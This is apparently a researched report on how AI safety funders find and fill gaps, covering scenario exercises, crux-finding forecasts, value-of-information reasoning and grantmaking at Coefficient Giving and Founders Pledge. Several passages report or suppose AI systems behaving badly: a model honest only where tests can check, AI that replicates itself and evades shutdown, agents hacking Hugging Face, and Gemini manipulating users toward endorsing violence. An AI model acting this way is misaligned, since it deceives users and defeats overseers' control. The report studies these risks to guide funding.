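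In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) build their scenarios around how governments respond to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard loss of control as the default outcome of building systems far more capable than humans. They rate each scenario for four dangers, including the world getting stuck with harmful values or a permanent dictatorship.

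| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

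They emphasise the lack of an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if governments decide to. They argue that it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability, so even people who doubt that AI will escape control have reason to want it. They also ask how the world could move from each of the other three scenarios to an Off Switch, or at least to a safer strategy.

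The four scenarios are largely strategies that governments could choose, and Barnett and Scher rate them on their own view of the dangers. Their ratings are therefore less independent of their conclusion than a rainfall model would be. Someone who expected AI systems to be easy to control, for example, would rate the US project as less risky. The description of the sabotage scenario is still useful whichever strategy one prefers. Stronger security for AI companies seems safe in most futures because it keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. But the sabotage scenario stays stable only if rival countries can see into one another's projects and disrupt them, so security that kept out foreign governments could make war more likely. A funder who counted only the futures in which a measure helps would miss this risk.

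Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, far more than any funder could pursue. They cite some earlier work but did not review the literature for every question, so a funder would still have to find out which ones other people are already answering.

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) follows one story in detail instead of comparing several. A fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research, and over the course of 2027 its systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the scenario's writers accepts that a vague account is more likely to come true, but he thinks the detail is worthwhile because it produces specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely.

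Early in the story, the company's safety team cannot tell whether its model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things the tests can check. Finding out would take mechanistic interpretability, which is not yet advanced enough. This need is serious and unmet, but not obviously neglected, since interpretability was already a large category in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers.

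The scenario's detail also made it possible to check its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on one coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The 65% figure depends on grouping the predictions by topic. Averaging them individually gives 75%, partly because seven of the fifteen concern computing power.

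At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A funder who relied on the original dates would have ruled out some work that now has time to finish.

For some plans, *AI 2027*'s error about competition matters more than its error about speed. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the project now estimates the real lead among top US companies at zero to two months. Any plan that relies on the leader using its head start for safety work has much less time than the scenario suggested.

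The AI Futures Project graded its own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and 2025 was the easiest part of the scenario to get right. The most alarming events come later. One reader commented that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

Newer exercises cover similar ground. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. But CFG sought feedback from the *AI 2027* team and joined a study group that Convergence Analysis had founded, so agreement among the three groups would not be independent evidence of a gap in preparation. Convergence's research agenda, *AI Clarity*, already describes the arrival of transformative AI within a decade as especially dangerous, because society would have little time to prepare.

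Role-play can find gaps that a written scenario misses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a government response. Someone in that position has to ask which agency can carry out an order, and may find that none has the authority.

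### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Imagining a future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. Philip Tetlock found this in the research behind his 2005 book on political forecasting. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were especially prone to this, yet they consistently forecast better overall than experts with rigid views, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of the book.

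Suppose a funder puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10%. It then writes four separate stories of how this could happen and gives each one a 5% chance because it seems plausible. The total is now 20%, although the funder has no new evidence. Adding detail to a story should make it less likely. For example, a story that requires five events in a row, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 17% chance overall.

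Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to widen the search. That is a good defence while a funder is listing candidate gaps, because checking an unlikely future takes a few hours, while leaving out a likely one could mean missing a serious risk. The defence is weaker once the funder starts dividing money, because any budget gives some futures more weight than others, even if nobody writes the weights down. A funder can protect itself by setting the total probability of an outcome before anyone writes stories about it, then dividing that total among the stories.

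Training may also help. In a large forecasting project, some participants received less than an hour of instruction a year in developing scenarios, while others learned probabilistic reasoning. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and calls this training a rare exception. The scenario course included instructions to consider best and worst cases and to make probabilities add up to 100%, which addresses the error that Tetlock found. However, the participants were forecasting events, and better forecasts may not lead to better grants.

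There is some evidence from real decisions. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which two government agencies had estimated would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the effect on taxpayers depended mainly on two: the chance of a very large attack, and how much a future Congress would pay to owners without insurance. The agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption, the guarantee saved money. Congress renewed it, but might have done so without RAND's analysis, and this is RAND's account of its own method.

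Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the water agency's revised plan, because they could accept it without accepting a forecast. AI funders who disagree about the chance of catastrophe might similarly agree on incident response.

The case for the government's AI scenarios is mostly that departments use them widely, as the Government Office for Science reports. Its health case study covers how the department ran the exercise, not any policy that changed as a result. Scenarios with dated predictions at least let people find out that they were wrong, but few experts learn enough from this unprompted. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, open-minded experts who were surprised by events revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that their own stated odds required, compared with 19% for experts with rigid views.

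## How do researchers find the questions on which priorities turn?

Expert surveys and scenarios raise more questions than anyone could study. Most of the answers would not change what a funder pays for, so before commissioning research it helps to identify the few questions whose answers would.

People call such a question a crux, but they use the word in two ways. A crux for a decision is a question whose answer would change what someone chooses. A crux for a disagreement is a question whose answer would bring people's views closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree almost entirely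 about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. After 2030 they will know whether it happened, and will nearly agree about the risk. But if both would think the same safety project was the best use of their money either way, the answer won't change what they fund.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for something more disruptive, an argument or fact that would overturn a whole strategy. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) gives the example of a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and working out how much drinking water to pour away, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. All the hiker's earlier reasoning about direction is now worthless.

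Bostrom's main example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could lead to new medicines and clean energy, but also to terrible weapons. If responsible people hold back because of the weapons, however, irresponsible people will develop it. But the responsible people are already ahead, so extra money would only leave everyone less time to prepare. Bostrom goes through several more reversals and sees no reason to think he has reached the last one. The arguments over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI reverse in much the same way.

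A crux is usually a question that somebody can already state, while a crucial consideration may be one that nobody has thought of. Bostrom suggests that people who try to improve the far future keep running into crucial considerations because they lack feedback. Billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results, but nobody can learn about the far future that way. Today's methods all start from questions that someone can put into words, so they are better at sorting known questions than at discovering that the overall direction is wrong.

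### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a question that research could answer with certainty, the formula is:

value of information = average payoff from choosing the best project in each case − highest average payoff of any single project

Suppose a funder can pay for project A or project B, and thinks slow and fast AI progress are equally likely.

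| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Project B | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Whichever is better | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

Without further information, the funder chooses A and expects 6. A funder who knew the answer in advance would choose A if progress were slow and B if it were fast, for an average of 8.5. The funder should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.5 to get the answer.

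Real studies are less reliable. One that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth 1.4, while one that was right 54% of the time would be worth nothing, because A would still look slightly better even after the study pointed to fast progress. An answer is also worth less to a funder who is already confident. If the chance of slow progress were 90%, even a study that was always right would be worth only 0.5.

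Now suppose that research could show how dangerous AI is. There is a one-in-three chance that the danger is worse than expected, which would double the value of both projects, and a two-in-three chance that it is milder, which would halve it. A would be worth 12 or 3, and B would be worth 11 or 2.75. The funder's estimate of the danger could be four times as high in one case as in the other, but A is the better choice in both, so the answer is worth nothing to this funder.

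The same answer would be valuable to a funder who could also spend the money outside AI, on a project worth 5. That funder would switch to the outside project if the danger were mild, which would raise the expected value from 6 to 7.33. Research on the overall level of AI risk may therefore matter a great deal to a foundation dividing its money between AI and global health, but very little to a fund that can only support AI work.

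### Argument maps and double crux

An argument map shows each claim in a debate as a box, with arrows to the claims that depend on it. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2022) mapped the debate about catastrophe from advanced AI, using published arguments and conversations with experts. It extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers how people might build very capable systems, how fast those systems might improve, what safety research could change and how humans might lose control. The team also began building a software version that could accept probabilities.

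Once two people have put numbers on the same claims, they can look for the claim they disagree about most. Suppose they agree that a catastrophe would need three things to happen, and both estimate the probability of each one, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| | Ann | Ben | Ben's total if he adopts Ann's figure for this claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses humans this century | 90% | 80% | 2.3% |
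| Such systems pursue harmful goals of their own | 60% | 10% | 12% |
| Society fails to stop them | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| Catastrophe (all three) | 27% | 2% | |

Ann and Ben should spend their time discussing harmful goals. People argue at length about how soon AI will surpass humans, but that argument would hardly affect Ben's estimate. The project's map is useful for this kind of exercise, but it was made to organise the debate and does not measure how much disagreement each claim explains.

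The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, popularised double crux, a way to do something similar in conversation. Each person says what would change their mind, and the two keep looking until they find a claim on which both their views depend. If Ann would stop supporting a grant on learning that AI systems rarely develop harmful goals, and Ben would start supporting it on learning that they often do, they can stop debating the grant and discuss the evidence about goals. This takes only two people and an hour or so, which makes it practical for grantmakers who disagree about an application. However, such conversations rarely leave a record that would let an outsider judge how often they work.

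### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has tried to find cruxes more systematically. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change this estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either outright or given an event earlier in the tree.

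The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One was whether AI systems will have shut people out of ordinary life on a large scale by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

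FRI scores a question by how much the answer should reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, as a percentage of what a perfect oracle would achieve. Its published figures match a standard formula from information theory. If H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty in a probability p, then a question with a chance q of a yes removes, on average:

H(p) − [q × H(estimate after yes) + (1 − q) × H(estimate after no)]

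A forecaster might give extinction a 20% chance and think there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of extinction would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Her uncertainty would drop from 0.500 to an average of 0.490, which is about 2% of the largest possible drop. Scores of a few per cent can therefore represent changes of opinion that most people would consider large.

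In a comparison with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, nine of 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best interview question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. The best platform question, about success in aligning very advanced AI, scored 0.28%.

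That is a low bar, since people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected those ten for what they reveal about extinction. The scores also come from only eight people, who were fairly sceptical and worked quickly. The method seems better established for generating questions than for ranking them. It is also resource-intensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most users write only one or two questions per interview.

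FRI's "value of information" score measures changes in belief, not in decisions. If the forecaster in the example would support the same safety project at any risk above 10%, the answer would not change her decision. To use these questions, a funder also has to write down which grant it would make after each answer, a step FRI leaves out.

### "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk"

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In this method, opponents agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

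Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in one-to-one video calls. In each call, both participants had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts of about an hour.

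The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Even the concerned group's drop overstates the effect of the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI.

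The table shows some of the questions, with each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
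| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

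The question about what evaluators find was the most useful for reducing disagreement between the groups. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured by years of further progress without one.

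Sceptics who start with a very low estimate can't expect to raise it much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So a small expected change doesn't mean that the sceptics were closed-minded. The study also looked at one question at a time, and several surprising events together could have a much larger effect.

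Each group's highest-scoring question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, and the groups' top five questions had nothing else in common. Deferring to peers is reasonable in a forecast, since trusted colleagues who changed their minds would presumably have learned something important, but such a question is hard for a funder to act on. A funder can't sensibly pay for alignment researchers to become less worried, though it can pay for research on whether AI systems evade shutdown.

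Treating the table as a list of things to encourage or prevent would be just as unwise, because most participants seem to have considered what they would learn about the world from an event, not what it would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new AI regulation might reduce risk and still make a forecaster more worried, because governments may have passed it in response to alarming developments. A funder deciding whether to support regulation needs an estimate of its effect, which these forecasts do not provide.

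Some of the more useful results for a funder came from outside the search for short-term cruxes. The sceptics and the concerned group both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable cognitive work by 2100. Their median estimates of the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

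That difference in dates could well change what funders decide to support. Someone who expects the danger in the 2040s has reason to fund safeguards that companies can use soon, while someone who expects it in the 2400s might prefer to build up institutions or train researchers. The difference between a 0.12% and a 20% chance of catastrophe this century may matter less for policy than it appears. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

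### The AI Worldviews Contest

Through its AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered prizes for essays that could change its mind on either of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, where AGI means AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. The second was how likely it is that, if AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe. The judges, who were Open Philanthropy staff, began with estimates of about 10% to 45% for the first question and 5% to 50% for the second. The six prizes ranged from $25,000 to $50,000 and totalled $225,000.

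Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the relevant concepts. An essay could also do well by identifying a crux that showed which research would be worth doing, even if it changed nobody's estimate.

The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports two first prizes. One went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years, and the other to an essay disputing that human evolution gives reason to expect AI systems to suddenly escape their training. FRI received a separate $75,000 for its earlier tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

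When a reader asked how much the organisation had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively changed the judges' views "a ton". He added that staff held varied opinions, and that a contest for the best challenges would naturally reward essays more sceptical than the judges. He gave no figures and mentioned no grant decision that would have been different. Another commenter complained that outsiders couldn't tell which points the judges had accepted, so most of the effort would probably be wasted.

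The contest could still have been good value. For a funder giving $100 million a year, the prizes would pay for themselves if the essays made one year's grants about 0.2% more effective, not counting the judges' and entrants' time. The choice of questions was a bigger weakness. A judge who lowered their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% might still support the same projects. Asking entrants which current grants were mistakes, and what evidence would show it, would have been closer to a search for decision cruxes.

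### When the crux can't be settled

Many good cruxes will be settled too late to guide funding. In the worked example, knowing whether progress will be slow or fast raises the expected payoff from 6 to 8.5. But if waiting for the answer would reduce each project's value by more than about 29%, the funder does better to choose A now. The highest-scoring question from the conditional trees may not be settled until 2050, when the answer could be of little use. Funders will make several more years of large grants before even the 2030 questions are settled.

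Earlier signs can help if people agree beforehand on how to interpret them. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of real demonstration that FRI's sceptics wanted. But it would not by itself settle the question about evaluators, because they would have to conclude that AI can do all three things outside the laboratory. People also tend to interpret such signs to fit what they already believe. If a system "resists shutdown", a worried forecaster may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor fault that technically meets the definition.

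Some disagreements are too general for any such event to settle. FRI's sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived. Statisticians call these starting points priors, the beliefs people hold before they look at the particular evidence. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often see the world differently. A shared list of questions may therefore leave out the terms in which one side thinks.

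Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation, because FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments had not materially moved either side in the earlier tournament. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents report somewhat more movement. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. However, many of these scientists could run an experiment together, which isn't possible for the question of extinction by 2100.

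Disagreements about values, such as how much the interests of AI systems should count, are even harder to resolve. More research won't remove them, but it may show that both sides support the same project anyway.

The structure of a model can also hide disagreements. The sceptics in FRI's study argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each side lists five requirements and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are met. The sceptics' model then puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.8⁵, or 33%. The other model puts the chance of survival at 33%, so the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Changing one of the probabilities wouldn't reveal that the real dispute is about how to structure the model.

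Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead if the steps depend on each other. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, the researcher Jaime Sevilla criticised a prize-winning essay for treating the stages of an AI catastrophe as independent. If three steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5% when they are independent but 50% when they always occur together.

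For a funder looking for neglected risks, the most serious omission may come from the choice of final question. FRI asked its interviewees and forecasters what would change their estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. A discovery that AI systems can suffer might barely change that estimate, and would then score close to zero however much it should change a funder's priorities. The same could happen with evidence about a dictatorship that kept everyone alive. A funder who cares about these outcomes has to repeat the exercise with a different final question.

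Some researchers doubt that probabilities are the right tool. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. It compares this to a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, a range that a single figure would hide.

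Research can be worth paying for even when the funder can't give a precise probability. Suppose the funder choosing between A and B can say only that the chance of slow progress is between 20% and 70%. It can't tell which project is better, because A is better only if that chance is above about 45%. But a reliable answer about whether progress will be slow would be worth at least 1.2 anywhere in that range, and up to 2.7 in the middle. The funder can therefore justify paying up to 1.2 for the research before anyone has agreed on a probability.

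## How do funders turn a gap into a project?

Once a funder decides a gap is worth filling, it needs a plan, a budget and people willing to do the work. Sometimes those people apply before the funder has noticed the gap. But for much of the work on advanced AI, nobody applies, so the funder has to look for someone.

### Investigating a cause

Coefficient Giving first checks a new area against its usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. If the area looks promising, researchers read the literature and meet experts, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. They then investigate whether the area offers enough strong giving opportunities to justify a new programme.

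Working in stages saves a lot of time. Suppose a funder has 20 candidate areas, and a shallow look at one takes two weeks of staff time while a deeper investigation takes 20 weeks. Investigating every area in depth would take 400 weeks. If shallow looks at all 20 leave only four to investigate in depth, the total falls to 120 weeks. But the funder may have dropped a good area among the other 16, and will probably never find out, because nobody goes back to check.

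A neglected area may also fail at the last stage because no organisation works on it yet. Coefficient aims to equalise marginal returns across its portfolio, so a new area has to compete with further grants in existing ones. The choice may then be between a grantee with a track record and an idea with no one to carry it out.

### From applications to headhunting

In passive grantmaking, the funder waits for proposals and investigates the ones it receives. The funder can still improve a proposal, for instance by suggesting a bigger budget for its best part. But this approach only reaches gaps that applicants have noticed and want to work on.

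A request for proposals gives applicants more direction because the funder describes the work it wants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists two open requests from Coefficient, both for field-building work such as training and events, with decisions within three months. Requests work best when there are already capable people who only need to hear that money is available.

Active grantmaking is for gaps where even a request for proposals would attract no good proposals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, divides it into three steps. The funder scopes a project or organisation that would fill the gap, finds a suitable founder, and persuades that person to accept the funding and build it.

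Better incident reporting, for example, is one of the gaps Muehlhauser lists. Coefficient would first work out who should report incidents, to whom, and what staff a new reporting body would need. It might then approach someone who has run a similar system in aviation, who would have to be willing to leave a secure job. Muehlhauser expects the founder to reshape the project around their own strengths and views. This probably makes for better organisations, but the new body may not fill exactly the gap the funder had in mind.

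Besides router software, crisis de-escalation and policy work in neglected countries, his examples include:

- better model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's AI should behave
- software to run the development and deployment of frontier models in confidential computing environments, which protect data even from whoever operates the machine
- tools for detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems in everyday use
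- technology for verifying that countries comply with AI treaties

Muehlhauser says people are already working on some of his examples, but not nearly at the scale and sophistication he would like. He doesn't estimate how large these shortfalls are. None of his examples concerns AI welfare or people's gradual loss of influence.

His main evidence is the lack of promising applications, which he is well placed to observe. But outsiders can't see the rejected applications to judge whether they were unpromising. People also tend to propose what they think a funder will pay for, so the funder's reputation may partly explain why few promising applications arrive. Announcing the gaps publicly partly tests this, because it gives anyone who had held back a reason to apply.

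Muehlhauser thinks active grantmaking has worked very well, but it takes much more staff time than investigating renewals and incoming applications. A funder that relies on it can pursue only a few gaps at once, and only those its own staff have thought of.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders. Coefficient's *About Project Tailwind* describes critical, basic problems that "no one owns" and names top talent as the bottleneck to solving them. Coefficient is also recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

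For Tailwind, Coefficient Giving publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 451* summarises the scope as technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. Founders can also propose their own ideas, and Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the best founders will probably have strong opinions about what to do. Tailwind therefore combines active grantmaking with an open call.

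Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million from Coefficient to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation. An exceptional team or an organisation with a strong record may get $20 million to more than $200 million. A founder whose idea is going well after three months can apply for the next level immediately. Coefficient recommends that founders first talk to people who may already be working on the problem. It will also consider paying for a new team at an existing organisation, which is sensible when the problem needs more work but not another organisation.

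Some projects can be companies. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that when Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, invest in AI companies, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. They do this so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect.

The call will miss some gaps by design. Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, which could exclude a project on AI welfare. It also filters out submissions that its systems identify as AI-generated, and it does not expect to answer everyone, so a good founder who used AI to polish their English might never learn why they heard nothing. Founders also cannot close gaps that exist because a government agency lacks legal authority.

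Tailwind could eventually provide better evidence about the gaps than Muehlhauser's list does. If Coefficient published how many credible proposals it received for each initiative, other funders could see which initiatives had too few people to do the work and which had people who only needed to be invited to apply.

### The money behind it

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, so its AI budget appears larger than in Manifund's table, where $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks.

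Not all of this money will reach projects in the year of the announcement. For example, Coefficient is giving Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. That is still at least 2.7 times the average annual support over the previous four years.

Coefficient treats the rising totals as a rough sign that it is finding more good opportunities. But the totals would also rise if it had lowered its standards or was giving more to the same organisations. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, the $160 million to Resolution, pays for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution is a new organisation in an established field, so the grant is weak evidence about whether anyone has started on treaty verification.

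Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Its AI-focused teams have 43 people, according to the bulletin, so $1 billion a year comes to about $23 million per person. Coefficient says it is hiring aggressively, although by mid-October it had just finished a hiring round and its careers page listed no open roles.

### Faster approval

Coefficient shortened its investigations and removed some steps to get more from its existing staff. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a three-month decision would have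 used up much of the time available for hiring.

The case for funding projects quickly is strongest if very capable AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient thinks it may. Coefficient also expects other donors to bring much more money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so those funded now should be better able to use later donations.

Whether lighter review is worth the extra mistakes depends on which is scarcer, money or staff time. Suppose a team receives 100 proposals for $1 million each, and 80 would do one unit of good while 20 would do none. With a quick review, the team can fund all of them. Adding a second review would catch half of the failures, but the team would only have time for 70 proposals.

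| | Quick review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals processed | 100 | 70 |
| Money spent | $100 million | $63 million |
| Good done if failures are harmless | 80 | 56 |
| Good done if each failure does three units of harm | 20 | 35 |

The second review does more good per dollar, but the quick review does more good in total if failed grants only waste money. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should therefore accept more failures. But if the harm from a bad grant is more than about 1.85 times the benefit of a good one, the second review is better overall, even though it reaches fewer projects.

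Funding political work could do harm. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes AI safety policy in Washington as a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow range of tactics. He warns that funding that is too concentrated and too visible rallies opponents, and could make politicians avoid the whole issue. A fast funder is likely to add to this problem, since it can approve a large grant to a familiar organisation much sooner than it can assess an unfamiliar one.

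Coefficient says it cut steps especially for grants clearly above its bar, which ought to limit the damage. But a grant may seem to clear the bar easily only because nobody has examined it for long. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes being short of time when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He worked well over the required hours, but could not seriously investigate every exciting application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Those rules presumably favour people and ideas the reviewer already recognises.

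Rapid growth also leaves grantees exposed if the money stops. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, have much of their wealth tied to AI. An organisation that had just tripled its staff could then lose several donors at once. Nobody knows how likely that is, but a funder could reduce the risk by paying for several years in advance, as Coefficient did for Epoch.

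### Founders Pledge's two gaps

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, worth about $1.16 million in total, that address two gaps. Regulators have the authority to test advanced AI but not enough capacity to do so, and the institutions that would use the tests are fragile or duplicate one another's work.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Evidence for the gap |
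|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of manipulation by AI, for the EU AI Office | Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on the same subject | The Office must enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results | A model's score on one benchmark can vary because testing conditions go unrecorded |
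| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions | Political support has weakened |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations | Dozens of groups responded separately to the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model |

This is more evidence than most funders publish for individual grants. Founders Pledge says Google is the only major AI company whose published safety framework formally tracks manipulation, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks. After FAR.AI reported its findings, Google cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points, so there is reason to think outside testing changes behaviour. Founders Pledge gives little evidence for the loss of political support in the UK beyond its own judgement.

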